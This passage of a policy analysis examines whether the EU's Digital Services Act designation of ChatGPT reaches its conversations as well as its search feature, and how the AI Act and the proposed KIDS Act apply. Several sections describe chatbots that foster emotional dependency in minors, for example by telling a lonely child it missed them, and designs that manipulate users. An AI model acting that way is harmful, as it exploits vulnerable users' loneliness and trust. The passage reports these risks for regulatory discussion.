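The Commission has previously designated apps for only one of their parts. In January 2026, it designated WhatsApp for its Channels feature and wrote that private messaging "remains explicitly excluded" from the scope of an online platform. Channels had 51.7 million average monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to The Star's *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine report in Tech Policy Press that the Commission also designated Snapchat, a photo-messaging app, for its social network and not for its messaging service.

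They cite Snapchat to show that the Commission does not usually separate a service's functions in its designations. But the example supports the narrow reading at least as well, because Snapchat's private messages did not become part of a platform when the Commission designated the app.

The act leaves private messaging out of its definition of a platform because the sender chooses the recipients, but it has no such rule for conversations with a chatbot. The Commission said openly that the messaging exclusion applied to WhatsApp. Seven months later, it called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and did not exclude any part of it. This is modest evidence that the Commission wanted to be able to apply the act to conversations, though it may only have postponed the question.

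ChatGPT also differs from WhatsApp technically. Meta can change how it recommends WhatsApp channels without affecting private messages, which have different authors and readers. In ChatGPT, the same model can both list election candidates and advise a user on whom to choose. If OpenAI trained the model to agree with users less readily, both its search answers and its conversations would change. Some measures would affect only search, such as giving official election websites more weight as sources. But many of the risks come from the model's general behaviour, and OpenAI could not sensibly assess that behaviour only in answers that use search.

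WhatsApp and Snapchat are therefore good precedents for designating an app because of one of its parts, but they are little help in deciding which parts of a single ChatGPT conversation the designation would cover.

### What could count as a related system

Article 34(1) requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", including algorithmic systems. The act does not define "related systems", but it requires providers to consider, among other things, how their content moderation and advertisement selection systems influence the risks. Neither is itself an intermediary service.

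A part of ChatGPT can therefore be a related system without being a search engine or any other kind of intermediary. The main advantage of Vermeulen and Lemoine's suggestion is that the Commission could require OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's conversations without first having to show that a model answering from its training is handling other people's information.

The Commission has already examined chatbots as parts of larger designated services. It included Grok in its investigation of X and demanded internal documents about Copilot as part of its supervision of Bing. OpenAI could object that Copilot was added to a search engine, whereas search was added to ChatGPT, and that it is odd to call the main product a system related to one of its own features. That is odd, but Article 34 does not require a related system to be smaller than the designated service. How closely the two work together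 seems a better test. In ChatGPT, the chatbot and its search feature share a model, a conversation and, if memory is on, information about the user.

The announcement is compatible with this approach. The European Commission wrote that it would gain powers to assess the functionalities behind the services "and, where applicable, any related system". But it wrote this about ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox together, so this does not mean it has found that conversation is a related system of ChatGPT search.

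Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 would be useful even if their argument failed, because how OpenAI designs its model, from the training data to the ranking of outputs, affects the information people receive from search. They apply recital 84, which identifies algorithmic amplification and curation as a source of systemic risk, to the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. This would let the Commission examine why ChatGPT relied on one local newspaper and ignored another when Ana asked about the candidates, but it would be of little use for her message saying she has nobody else to talk to.

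### Emotional dependency and addictive design

That last message is the kind that most concerns Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament and one of the DSA's main negotiators. She called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and warned that the act's toughest duties do not cover dangers from the chatbot itself, according to The Next Web. She gave the examples of emotional dependency and designs that manipulate users or keep them hooked. She wants the Commission to explain how current law deals with these. The Next Web connects her concern with lawsuits over chatbots used as companions, including one by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine in California.

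Schaldemose is right if the narrow reading is correct. Dependency usually develops over many conversations, and few of them need a web search. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message may look harmless, but over weeks or months the child may come to rely on the chatbot in place of other people. OpenAI would miss this pattern if it assessed only the answers that ChatGPT based on web pages.

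Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now is more hopeful, seeing the designation as an opportunity to examine OpenAI's design decisions and treat ChatGPT as a product. The Commission has taken this approach to social networks. Its reply to the European Parliament (European Commission, 2026) lists proceedings against TikTok, Instagram and Facebook over the effects of algorithms and addictive design on minors, and a preliminary finding in February that TikTok's addictive design broke the act.

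These cases support Leufer's view that the Commission can treat design as a systemic risk, but they do not settle which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers. TikTok's feed is plainly part of the platform the Commission designated, so the Commission did not have to argue that the two were related. For ChatGPT, the Commission would first have to argue that the addictive part was related to the part it had designated, unless it had designated the whole service.

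The Commission's case for including a feature would be strongest where search and conversation share it. Memory, for example, can change which restaurants ChatGPT searches for and also let it ask a lonely user about last night's argument. A feature that only generates messages urging users to stay has no obvious connection with search. To include it, the Commission would probably have to argue that the model and the conversation around it form one system, whatever the user is talking about.

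The European Commission listed minors and mental well-being among the risks that all three newly designated services must assess. OpenAI must therefore consider harm to users' mental health. But because the list was not specific to ChatGPT, it does not establish that OpenAI must consider harm from conversations in which ChatGPT never searches.

### The question that members of Parliament asked

A cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had raised this problem with the Commission months earlier, in December 2025. They asked whether it should treat ChatGPT's search and conversational functions as one service or as separate ones, and whether separating them would leave gaps in regulation (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*). Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* had also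 described this choice as the key question.

Virkkunen's written answer of 2 February 2026 was probably the reply to these members. Stieffatre reported only the part about when the Commission hoped to finish. The Commission appears to have made no public statement on the scope since September, and it has not yet published the full decision.

The Commission's silence may be deliberate. Saying now that the designation covers only search would limit its own investigations before it has seen OpenAI's first risk assessment, and saying that it covers every conversation would invite an argument over whether ChatGPT is an intermediary when it answers from training. OpenAI still has to decide what to include in that assessment, which is due in January 2027. Leaving out conversations would be risky, because the Commission could later find the assessment incomplete.

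### What the AI Act adds

OpenAI has separate duties under the AI Act as a developer of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and run in many products. All such developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to The Next Web, enforcement began at the end of August 2026, when the Commission questioned AI companies about their security procedures.

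"Systemic risk" means something different in each law. In the AI Act, it is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to The Next Web, an expert group singled out the risks of nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. Leufer told Politico that the guidance focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights.

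The Next Web goes further and argues that a teenager's dependency on a chatbot is not a systemic risk under the AI Act. That is too categorical, because the Act's definition also mentions effects on public health and fundamental rights. But dependency fits the definition awkwardly, since the harm comes largely from the tone, the memory and the other choices that OpenAI makes for the product. OpenAI could use the same model, with the same capabilities, in a programming tool and in a chatbot that tells users it misses them, and only the chatbot would be likely to make a lonely teenager dependent.

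The AI Act also bans some manipulative and exploitative uses of AI, whichever model a product runs on. Roeingh notes that legislators did not design this ban with people's relationships with chatbots in mind.

Mast suggests that the two laws could complement each other, with the AI Act covering risks in the model and the DSA also covering the service that people use. Citizen Digital's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* quotes Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface, who said that the DSA "could widen the scope" of OpenAI's existing duties to manage risk. Digital Watch quotes Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, making much the same point. How much the DSA adds depends on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. On the narrow reading, the AI Act covers the model and the DSA covers search, but neither clearly covers the way OpenAI turns the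 model into a companion.

Recital 118 of the AI Act offers some support for a wider reading. It places models embedded in a designated search engine under the DSA's rules on managing risk, to the extent that they are embedded. A developer that follows those rules is presumed to meet the corresponding duties of the AI Act, except for significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. The model behind ChatGPT search is clearly embedded in the search engine, but the phrase "to the extent" leaves open whether this is also true when the same model talks to a user about her anxiety.

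The wide reading would require OpenAI to examine the same conversations under both the DSA and the AI Act. PYMNTS noted in 2025 that their risk frameworks are not perfectly aligned. This is a stronger reason for the Commission to coordinate the assessments than to leave conversations out of the DSA, since the AI Act was not written to replace an assessment of the finished service.

### Rules written for chatbots

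On 17 September 2026, less than three weeks after the designation, the Commission proposed rules that would apply directly to conversations with chatbots. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

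Roeingh explains that Article 14 of the proposal would require AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. These duties would not depend on whether ChatGPT searched the web or how many users it had.

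The Commission would have had reasons to make the proposal even if it took the wide view of ChatGPT's designation, because small chatbots are outside the DSA's top tier and Articles 34 and 35 contain no specific rule on simulated friendship. The proposal therefore need not be an admission that the DSA does not cover conversations. Galissaire (2026) points out in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the DSA already requires online platforms to protect minors. As a search engine, ChatGPT does not have that duty, so the proposal would add more to its obligations than to those of Reddit or Roblox.

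Roeingh doubts that providers can easily tell attachment from dependency. A teenager may return to a chatbot for comfort without obvious harm. A chatbot's agreeable, empathetic manner can also come from its training, which Article 14 does not expressly address. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, which would protect only minors. If Ana is an adult, her protection would still depend on how the Commission interprets the DSA.

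Amending the DSA could settle the question for adults. In May 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, asked the EU to add "online chatbots" as a category alongside platforms and search engines when it reviews the act in 2027. It also urged the Commission to designate large standalone chatbots as search engines in the meantime (CCDH, 2026). A separate category would bring chatbots under the act whether or not they searched the web, and legislators could write duties for conversation instead of adapting those for search.
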